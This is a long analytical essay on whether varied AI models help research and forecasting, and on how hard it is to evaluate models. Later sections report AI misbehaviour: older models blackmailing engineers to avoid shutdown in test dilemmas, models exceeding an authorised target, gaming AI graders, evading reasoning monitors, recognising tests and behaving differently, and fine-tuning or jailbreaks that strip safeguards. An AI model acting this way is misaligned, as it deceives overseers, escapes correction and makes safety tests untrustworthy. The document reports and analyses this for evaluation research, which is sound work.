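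Forecasting is a harder test, because nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams drawn from five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament, such as whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum by July. It scored every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best team combined two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

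Grok 4 was only the third-best model by itself, but it was the hardest to replace. On a scale where constant answers of 50 per cent score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points. Excluding the fine-tuned model lowered it by 0.6 points, and excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because their predictions were nearly the same. The fine-tuned model's differences came at least partly from post-training, which is encouraging for developers who can't afford to pretrain a second model.

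Aitchison and colleagues conclude that taking every forecast from the strongest model is the wrong strategy. But their search for the best team of five forecasts could not test that strategy, because it allowed at most three forecasts from each model. They also picked the best of 101 teams on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which inflates its score. In a separate comparison that did include single models, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, and adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7.

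A larger test, with 4,974 questions, supports the general finding. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), a weighted pool of models had a Brier score of 0.0873, compared with 0.0946 for the best single model. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better.) An external forecast did better than either, at 0.0757, but combining it with the models lowered the score further, to 0.0732.

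Football forecasting is a case where a mixed team did not beat the best single model. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven models, whose Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546 (lower is better). Averaging their forecasts gave a score only 0.0047 better than the average model's, so it must have been slightly worse than the best model's, although the difference was not statistically significant. The best model was already about as accurate as the bookmakers' odds, so the other models may have had little to add.

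Discussion also seems to help mixed groups more. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which deliberation made forecasts more accurate in groups of different models but not in groups of instances of the same model. The experiment did not measure whether the models' errors differed, so the reason is uncertain. The survey also reports that giving each agent its own share of the evidence prevented herding, and a developer can do that with instances of one model.

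### Groups that agree too soon

A team can lose its initial variety once its members start talking. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which groups of agents wrote more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. The main experiments used instances of one model, DeepSeek-V3, with different roles. For each topic and arrangement, 50 separate groups each wrote a proposal.

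Groups of early-career researchers without a senior member produced the most variety, with a Vendi score of 8.1, and groups of experts from different disciplines produced the least, at 4.7. A person assembling a diverse team would expect the opposite. Groups that followed a senior leader varied about as little as groups with no roles. Combining expertise with a hierarchy or a fixed division of roles caused the loss of variety. Seniority was not the whole cause, because senior roles produced more variety than junior ones when all members spoke as equals.

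The experts' proposals got slightly higher marks for quality, 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9 for the early-career groups, though a model gave those marks. Increasing group size from three members to seven raised the effective number of different proposals only slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3.

Two simple rules, both usable with a single model, preserved more variety. In one, every agent wrote down its ideas before seeing anyone else's, which gave the discussion a more varied start. In the other, the group split into subgroups, which kept agents criticising each other's ideas for longer. Chen, Tong and colleagues also tried groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the same kinds of group were again more varied than the others. A developer who pays for several models and then puts a senior agent in charge could therefore lose much of the benefit.

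These results agree with Singer and Garzino Demo's advice to keep clusters of agents separate and not have them all report to one manager. But nobody carried out the proposals, so the experiments can't show whether the more varied groups had better ideas.

### Models that train on each other's text

Some researchers worry that training on AI-written text will lead to knowledge collapse, in which the ideas in circulation become steadily narrower and less accurate. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having more models slows the process.

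Hodel and West divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text into 1, 2, 4 or 16 equal parts and fine-tuned one copy of a small pretrained model on each part. The models then wrote continuations of passages from the original text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled these continuations, divided them equally among the models as training data for the next round, and repeated this for ten rounds. After each round they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on.

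The single model did best at first because it had all the data. It lost its overall lead within two or three rounds and kept getting rapidly worse. The 16 models started badly because each had only about 50,000 tokens to learn from, but then improved. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best. The best number of models increased with the number of rounds, probably because a model learns little from its own output but can still learn from text by a model that saw different data.

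So there was a best degree of diversity, which depended on the circumstances. With models almost three times as large, a group of 16 did best, but that was the largest group Hodel and West tried, so the best number could be higher. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in every round reduced the damage but did not change the best number much.

The largest of these models had 350 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Real developers also filter their data and keep far more human text than the experiment did. The experiment measures how well models preserve what people had already written, so a group of models could score perfectly without ever producing a new idea.

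### Research by machines

A team of models can become more accurate without discovering anything, by picking the right option more often. To discover something, it has to produce an option that nobody gave it, and the result has to hold up on evidence that wasn't used in the search. The voting experiments and the forecasting tests both measure accuracy. The answers to the forecasting questions were unknown, but the possible outcomes were fixed in advance. Maryanskyy and colleagues measured which answers judges preferred, and Chen, Tong and colleagues measured variety.

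Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), researchers working with Anthropic, come closer to measuring discovery in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and seeking power. For each kind, five instances of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each method for about 30 minutes on one processor, and posting the results for the others to see.

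The score measured what share of the gap between the untreated model and perfect behaviour a method closed. It combined three to five benchmarks so that a method had to improve all of them. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods are discoveries in a modest sense because they worked and nobody had given them to the agents, though most were variations on published techniques.

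Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. A researcher who could have run one experiment and fixed the problems it revealed might have done much better.

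The agents succeeded with methods that varied very little. Ninety-eight per cent of their methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 per cent of those against power-seeking used preference training. In each case the agents followed the dominant approach in the literature.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no sign that this convergence hurt results, since how widely a team searched was not correlated with how well it did. They also tried to widen the search directly, in work on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), by starting some teams with five different human ideas, some with one, and some with none. Converting the published entropies gives the teams with five ideas the equivalent of about 3.7 equally common kinds of method at the start, and the teams with one idea 2.8. The difference had vanished after about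 20 methods, and in the second half of the search all the teams were down to about 1.3. Their scores were statistically indistinguishable, though the teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead.

One experiment hints that the usual search can miss valuable methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated the search for two behaviours, power-seeking and sycophancy, but allowed only proposals that a judging model rated as surprising. The resulting methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate audit, where another model tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation, the surprising method for power-seeking was far safer than the usual one, but the surprising method for sycophancy was worse than the usual one and barely better than no treatment. Two cases are too few to say how often the usual search misses something valuable.

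Convergence also does little harm only if the team settles on a good kind of method. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner restricted one sycophancy team to plain imitation of examples, it closed at most 4.5 per cent of the gap, compared with 26.4 per cent for an unrestricted team, even though the restricted team tried more methods. The unrestricted agents could have settled on a poor kind of method by themselves, but they changed methods when the evidence favoured it. On jailbreaks, for example, they switched to preference training once it started to do better. They got a result every half hour, so they had many chances to notice that another approach worked.

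*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a more harmful kind of convergence in a similar setting. In its experiments, a model repeatedly edited a program, usually one that trains another model, and kept each edit that improved a score. Over 500 rounds, the wording of the edits stayed just as varied, but the number of different kinds of edit fell by 50 to 70 per cent, as the model kept changing different lines of code to do the same few things.

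Much of the apparent progress also failed to carry over to related tests that the model had not been optimising. After 300 rounds, the improvement in the score was 2.0 to 2.6 times the improvement on those tests. In one task, training a small language model, the loss fell by 0.142 on the loop's own data but by only 0.058 on the other tests. Hundreds of rounds of adapting to the score added little to the improvement on the other tests. He and colleagues compared the full loop with a crude alternative that picked edits at random from the model's first-round proposals. The random edits raised the loop's own score only about half as much, but the published figures imply that they achieved 81 to 98 per cent of the full loop's improvement on the other tests.

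Narrowing was accompanied by a measurable loss in He and colleagues' study but not in the Anthropic study, possibly because the tests differed. Their loops optimised one score, while the Anthropic agents had to improve several benchmarks at once without harming general abilities. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored a team on a single benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, closed 2 per cent on a second, and made the model worse on a third. Using a varied set of tests may therefore provide some of the benefit that people hope to get from a varied team.

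Better testing probably isn't enough on its own, because He and colleagues also got better results by widening the search without changing the tests. They steered the model towards kinds of edit it had neglected and rejected proposals that were too similar to recent ones. The share of the loop's gains that carried over to a final set of tests rose from 41 to 67 per cent, with almost no loss in the loop's own score. Occasionally checking against a second set of tests, and undoing edits when the two sets disagreed, raised the share to 74 per cent. Raising the model's temperature had almost no effect.

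All of these gains and the Anthropic results came from a single model at a time, so neither study tests a mixed team. He and colleagues ran one of their tasks separately with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, and the search narrowed with each of them. If the three models narrow to different kinds of edit, a loop that alternates between them could keep finding improvements after each model alone had run out. If they all return to the same few edits, such as adjusting the learning rate, alternating would add little beyond what He and colleagues achieved by steering one model.

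## What shared AI models do to the variety of human science

Human scientists may also explore a narrower range of questions when many of them rely on the same AI tools. This could happen even if every tool gave accurate answers. When a tool makes some questions much easier to answer, scientists have a reason to neglect the others.

### Monocultures of knowing

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, described four roles that scientists hope AI will fill. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses. A Surrogate stands in for data that are hard to collect, such as human participants' answers. A Quant analyses large datasets, and an Arbiter reviews papers. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists who trust AI in these roles to favour questions that suit it, usually ones with plenty of numerical data and something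 to predict. They call the result a monoculture of knowing, by analogy with a field planted with one crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to a single disease.

Social science has a precedent for a new tool changing which methods researchers use. When online studies became popular, researchers used more questionnaires, which are easy to put online, and fewer direct measures of behaviour. This shift happened without anyone having to decide that behaviour mattered less.

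The scientists involved may not notice the change. Suppose an AI tool lets the ecologist identify every insect in thousands of trap photographs. After publishing a dozen papers on which species are declining, she could easily feel that she has covered the subject, even though nobody has sampled the soil where many of the larvae live. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of exploratory breadth.

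They also warn of a monoculture of *knowers*, in which one AI system, carrying assumptions from its developers and training data, replaces researchers with different backgrounds. More varied models could plausibly help with this. It is less clear that they would help with a monoculture of knowing, because ten different models might all be most useful for the same task, analysing the photographs.

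### Topics in 41 million papers

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which Nature published in 2026, Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues tried to measure the narrowing. The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a small language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and its decisions mostly agreed with those of human experts. It found about 311,000 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

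Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of this gap probably reflects who chooses to use AI. The researchers also compared scientists who started using AI in their third year with others who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users had 24 per cent more citations and published 10 per cent more papers. AI may well have caused some of this much smaller difference.

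To measure the range of topics, they used an embedding model to place each paper in a space of 768 dimensions. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field and found the centre $c$ of each group. A group's range was the distance from its centre to its farthest paper $p_i$:

$$\max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

After 1,000 repetitions, the median range of the AI papers was 4.63 per cent smaller. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

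The study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI, although the paper's abstract describes the result as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers and still add to the overall range. They would narrow science as a whole only if they replaced work on other topics, and the study doesn't show how often that happened. AI papers make up less than 1 per cent of all the papers, so any such effect over the whole period must have been small, though their share has grown quickly.

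The 22 per cent fall in "engagement between scientists" also refers only to how often papers that cite the same earlier paper cite each other. If ten papers cite the same earlier paper, they form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20 per cent, and a 22 per cent fall would leave about seven such pairs. Hao and colleagues found a difference of this size between papers citing AI work and papers citing other work, and describe the papers citing AI work as "lonely crowds" around popular topics. But the papers citing an AI paper also covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other papers, so some of them may have had little reason to cite each other.

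Hao and colleagues report, as evidence of duplicated work, that the most similar pairs of papers that did not cite each other were much more alike than the most similar pairs that did. However, they compared about 539 million non-citing pairs with 52 million citing pairs, and the most similar pairs in a larger set will usually be more alike.

Most of the AI in the study is also old. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. Only about 12 per cent of the papers date from 2023 or later, and the results for those years were in the same direction but less certain. The method also counts a paper as non-AI if its title and abstract do not mention using AI, even if its hypothesis came from a chatbot.

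### Trends across whole fields

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) supports the finding that AI papers cluster. It examined 227 million works and separated those that used AI as a method from those that only discussed it. The works that used AI concentrated on fewer topics and relied more on conventional statistical frameworks. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that AI papers were more novel on average. Both findings can be true, because a hundred papers could each apply a neural network to a new kind of scan and still resemble one another.

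Studies of whole fields give little sign that science has narrowed since ChatGPT appeared. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the vocabulary differed between pairs of papers in a set of 2.5 million from 2015 to 2025. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but at a nearly steady rate from 2015, as researchers converged on deep learning. In the biomedical fields it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but most of the apparent decline came from journals adopting the same boilerplate, such as statements about licences and authors' contributions. The faster fall disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 of these standard phrases. An average over pairs could still miss the disappearance of a few small topics, because two random papers have almost nothing in common to begin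 with.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4 per cent in 2022 to 35.5 per cent in 2025, well above the earlier trend. Papers also became more evenly spread across topics, which suggests that scientists were not narrowing science as a whole by all moving into the same new field.

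In one study, scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing explored more, and the gap widened after 2022. But they had already explored more before AI writing tools were common, so the study can't show that AI caused the change.

### The same task for humans and AI

Experiments can test more directly whether AI makes research more alike. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used a question that 73 human teams had already studied using the same data: whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams had chosen different countries, years and statistical methods, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues had two agents that write and run code, Claude Code and Codex, each do the task 20 times, and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

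Two statistical analyses can be compared by taking all the choices made in either one and calculating what share appear in both. Two analyses by human teams typically shared about 45 per cent of their choices, as did two by Claude Code, while two by Codex shared 70 per cent. Researchers who handed this question to Claude Code would have kept about as much variety as the human teams had, but with Codex they would have lost some. An analysis by Claude Code and one by Codex typically shared 55 per cent, so adding Codex to a group of Claude Code instances would not have made the group more varied on this measure.

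Both agents chose a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10 per cent of Claude Code's runs and 5 per cent of Codex's. Nearly all the agents' analyses would have missed an effect found only there. The agents could also search the web, where the human teams' study was already available, so some of the variety in the agents' analyses may have come from that study.

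The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, but Claude Code's conclusions were easy to influence. When the prompt asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of its reports supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, although its estimates barely changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5.

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* tested theories instead of analyses. The study asked 73 social scientists and 25 language models to predict which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the share of women among its authors, go with a discussion of racial or gender inequality. They also had to predict which pairs of features matter in combination, and to explain their predictions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the patterns in the data, and 0 is what guessing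 would produce:

| Prediction | Average human | Average model | All humans combined | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The average model did as well as the average scientist or better, except on the last task, where neither did better than chance. But combining predictions helped the humans more, because their errors differed more. On single features for race, the humans' combined predictions were clearly better than the models', even when the groups were the same size. The other differences between the combined predictions were not statistically significant.

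The humans' explanations were also more varied. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the models' explanations fell into a dense cluster of similar texts, compared with 10 to 32 per cent of the humans'. Using 25 of today's models therefore did not reproduce the variety of a group of scientists. The researchers suggest testing teams of several humans and one strong model, which they think might do better than teams of one human and many models.

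The variety among humans was limited too. The share of female authors was one of the strongest predictors of papers about race, but only 18 of the 98 participants, human and AI together, correctly picked it.

### A simulated adviser

In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (2025), O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues simulated a community whose members take advice from AI and learn from one another over time, which none of the experiments above studied. Each of 100 scientists has a research approach made up of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depends on five others, so improving one part can make another worse, and many approaches can't be improved by any single change even though better ones exist. In each round, a scientist copies a better approach from a colleague, asks the AI, or changes one choice at random and checks whether it helps.

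The AI can advise on only four of the 20 choices. A shared adviser copies those four from one of the most successful scientists. A personalised adviser tries all 16 combinations of the four and recommends the one that works best with the scientist's other choices. Scientists ignore advice that would make their approach worse.

With the shared adviser, the scientists' approaches quickly became alike and the community settled on a mediocre solution, as Zollman's communities could when everyone heard everything. The personalised adviser preserved more variety, and its community did best when scientists consulted it at a quarter of their opportunities. When they consulted it at three quarters, that community also got stuck, and the best results then came from a community in which only half the scientists had the AI. In one version, scientists who asked the AI gave up a turn of exploring. Its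 advice rarely helped late in the simulation, so those who kept asking wasted turns while those without it kept exploring.

The personalised adviser is a single system that fits its advice to each user, so its success provides little evidence about the value of different models. It also has better information, because it tests every option while the shared adviser only copies. The study may also overstate how much consulting an adviser gets in the way of experiments, since a real scientist can consult a chatbot and still run an experiment the same day.

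Bao and colleagues also favour partial use of AI, based on a mathematical model. They assume that AI increases the number of studies but also makes errors more correlated, adds shared bias and hides more null results. Under these assumptions, a mixture of human and AI research produces more knowledge than full automation. The best share of AI is lower in mature fields, where extra studies add less. The conclusion depends on how large the assumed harms are.

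### Whether different models would help

Researchers usually train a new support vector machine for each project, so many of the teams in Hao and colleagues' study did not share a model. If those teams' work still covered a narrower range of topics, the similarity of today's chatbots can't be the main reason.

Hao and colleagues put more weight on data. The more often papers on a topic mentioned words like "data" and "dataset", the more of them used AI. The correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. Funding and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference. Counting such words is a crude way to measure how much data exists, though. Data also can't be the whole explanation, because AI papers still covered less ground when Hao and colleagues compared topics with similar amounts of data.

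Careers may also affect which problems scientists choose. Evans told Riddle (2026), an NPR reporter, that scientists who use AI are more likely to go on to lead a laboratory. If so, each scientist has a reason to choose problems on which AI gives quick, measurable results, whichever company's model they use. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey preferred familiar hypotheses, which would add to this pressure.

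More varied models could help most where scientists ask AI for ideas or judgements, because a shared model gives many of them the same advice. Today's models seem too similar to help much, judging by the theory-building experiment. A model trained on different data might help more, but someone would first have to collect that data. The University of Chicago's summary of Hao and colleagues' study recommends gathering new data and rewarding work in areas where data is scarce.

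Better AI might also reverse the narrowing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to fill gaps between known results, so scientists do more incremental work. They turn to more novel research only when AI is capable enough. Messeri and Crockett expect more convincing AI to make the problem worse, because scientists will trust it more. The increase in exploration that Zheng and colleagues found after 2022 fits Gans's prediction better, but scientists may have had other reasons to change fields.

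## Why novel models and novel results are hard to evaluate

Judging a new result and judging an unfamiliar model are separate problems. If the ecologist's radar model reports that the insects have taken a new migration route, she can check by putting traps along it. But she can't use the traps to learn whether the model sometimes invents records or acts outside the limits she set. A proof can be correct even if the model that wrote it cheats on other tasks, and even a thoroughly dependable model can propose a false theory.

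### Proofs, experiments and proposals

Formal proofs are the easiest new results to judge. A proof checker tests each step against fixed rules, so a valid argument passes however strange it is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to understand the proof or find it plausible. Mathematicians could therefore accept the proofs of 2026 before almost anyone understood them.

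Testing a laboratory claim takes months, and the result is rarely a plain yes or no. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives examples from the search for solid electrolytes, which carry ions inside a battery. A high conductivity reading may come from the shape of the sample instead of the material itself. Experienced researchers can recognise a curve with the wrong shape, often without being able to explain how. They learned this skill from earlier measurements, so their judgement is probably least reliable for a material unlike any they have measured.

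*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that old data reveal correlations under past conditions and can't reliably predict the effect of something nobody has tried. A new drug therefore needs a trial with volunteers, which is slower than testing a hypothesis on existing records. Volunteers are also harder to find when a drug targets a narrower group of patients. If AI divided a disease with 10,000 willing patients into 50 subtypes, each with its own drug, the average trial could recruit at most 200.

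A research proposal has no result to check, so someone has to judge whether the work would be worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can make this judgment for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

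Before these discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after them. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from 92 pairs in which a researcher with that level of confidence scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would choose the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent in about 95 per cent of attempts, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing.

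Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 scored 51 per cent, while the older Opus 4.5 scored 54. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Progress in mathematics had evidently not improved this kind of judgement.

Models did much better on a benchmark that let them see how their ideas turned out. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model used the result to design the next one. The best human expert used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to match their score, though the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, so they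 don't isolate the effect of feedback. But feedback lets a researcher recover from a poor first choice, which a judge of proposals can't do.

### Judges that undervalue the unfamiliar

A judge whose mistakes all count against unusual ideas can do particular harm to a team of differing models. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was newer. The models' answers correlated with the experts' choices at 0.36 to 0.51, so the experts tended to prefer the proposals that the models considered newer. The models could recognise novelty but gave it little or no weight in their own choices, which had almost no relation to their novelty ratings (correlations between −0.22 and 0.12).

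Suppose a judge scores a mixed team's explanations out of ten but takes two points off anything unusual, because nearly everything in its training data supports the usual explanations. It gives the pesticide explanation the 6 it deserves, but gives a changed migration route 5 instead of 7. Even if the ecologist added twenty models that each supplied an unusual explanation deserving a 7, the judge would still choose pesticides. Asking the judge again would not help, and a panel of similar models would probably share the bias.

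Human experts only partly solve this problem. The answer key in TASTE consists of researchers' opinions, and Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher had a strong opinion. This made the benchmark more reliable, but it probably removed some of the most original proposals, since original ideas tend to divide people. About 23 per cent of the researchers' disagreements came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 per cent came from different views on how much novelty, importance and feasibility should count. A model with a perfect score would reproduce the taste of a few researchers. Experts can also agree strongly and be wrong, as a panel of crystallographers probably would have been about Shechtman's fivefold pattern in 1982.

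Models can also exploit other models that judge their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thought GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but a team that uses an AI judge to reward bold ideas would encourage its members to learn this skill.

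### What a clean test can promise

Judging a model means watching how it behaves. Say a tester gives a model 300 tasks and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 4.9 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure, and a model that fails more often has a smaller chance. If a model gets through all 300, the tester can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

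This is modest assurance for a widely used model, because a company that runs a million tasks a day could have nearly 10,000 failures a day without contradicting the test result.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and later use to resemble them. Three hundred rewordings of one scenario may be worth little more than a single trial. And if a share $s$ of the later work is unlike anything in the tests, the tests set no limit on failures in that share. The limit on the overall failure rate then becomes

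$$(1-s)\times 1\% + s$$

| Share of work unlike the tests | Limit on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 51% |

The model may also behave well in unfamiliar work, but the 300 trials don't show that it will. A program that answers questions about electricity bills can stay close to the situations in the top row, but a system built to look beyond existing knowledge will spend more time in those in the lower rows, and testers can't write realistic trials for situations nobody has imagined.

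Even ordinary office work can differ a good deal from benchmark tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its combined benchmark index.

A score of zero failures on a test also does not show that a model's true failure rate is zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the range of plausible true rates depends on the number of trials. Fifty trials without a failure, for example, would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent. OpenAI also based the test on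 a known incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, so the result may not apply to new kinds of failure. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Whether good conduct carries over

Nobody can test every situation, so developers depend on good conduct carrying over from training to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that some good conduct does carry over. They studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

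Training the model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas worked better than the more direct method. It reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero and used 3 million tokens of training text, compared with about 85 million for the direct method. The model also did better in a separate automated assessment. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should act and why, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut misbehaviour by more than two-thirds, even though the stories were unrelated to the test scenarios.

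In this experiment, a model applied what it had learned from advising others to its own decisions. This is evidence that training can carry over, but the training and the test both used written ethical dilemmas. Going from writing advice to running a chemistry laboratory for a month is a larger change.

In December, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible if most methods generalize poorly and Kutasov and colleagues found some of the exceptions. Someone testing a new model would then have difficulty knowing whether it was trained with a method that generalizes well.

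The same safety training can also affect different models differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave before giving them the usual alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on the earlier documents. Very different pretraining data might make a larger difference. A developer who builds the radar model therefore can't assume that a method proven on an ordinary language model will have the same effect.

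### The cost of each variant

A company that sells one model can spread the cost of testing it over all its customers, but testers may still struggle to keep up with the model's versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of biological risks that covered several configurations of the same underlying model and took 18 days from first access to final report. When OpenAI switched off the separate programs that check for dangerous biology, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

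Official testers don't always get to examine the final version of a model. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak (a general way around the safeguards) for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute couldn't properly verify the final configuration.

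If a thousand organisations each had a customised model and an expert needed ten minutes to judge each trial, judging 300 trials would take 50 hours per model and 50,000 hours in total, or nearly 30 working years. Automated judges would cost much less, but their mistakes would have to be rare. Luck also matters more with so many models. If every model failed 1 per cent of the time, about 49 of the thousand would get through 300 trials without a failure.

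Customising a model can weaken its safety training, so testing only the original is not enough. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data also weakened its safeguards, though less. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Current models may be more robust than these older ones, but finding out requires testing the customised versions.

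Thinking Machines, which wants organisations to own and adjust their models' weights, accepts that anyone who can do this can also make a model harmful. The company hopes that research will make customised models safer without taking ownership away from their users. It also argues that letting prompts change a central model's deeper habits would leave that model open to repeated attacks. But customising weights is meant to change deeper habits, which may include those that earlier safety tests examined.

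### Models that recognise tests

Test results can also fail to reflect ordinary use because the model detects that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, the 300-trial calculation can be badly wrong. A model might misbehave 5 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. Its chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure would be about one in five million if it recognised none of them as tests, but 22 per cent if it recognised 90 per cent of them. A tester who saw no failures in 300 trials would then put the failure rate below 1 per cent when it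 was really 5 per cent.

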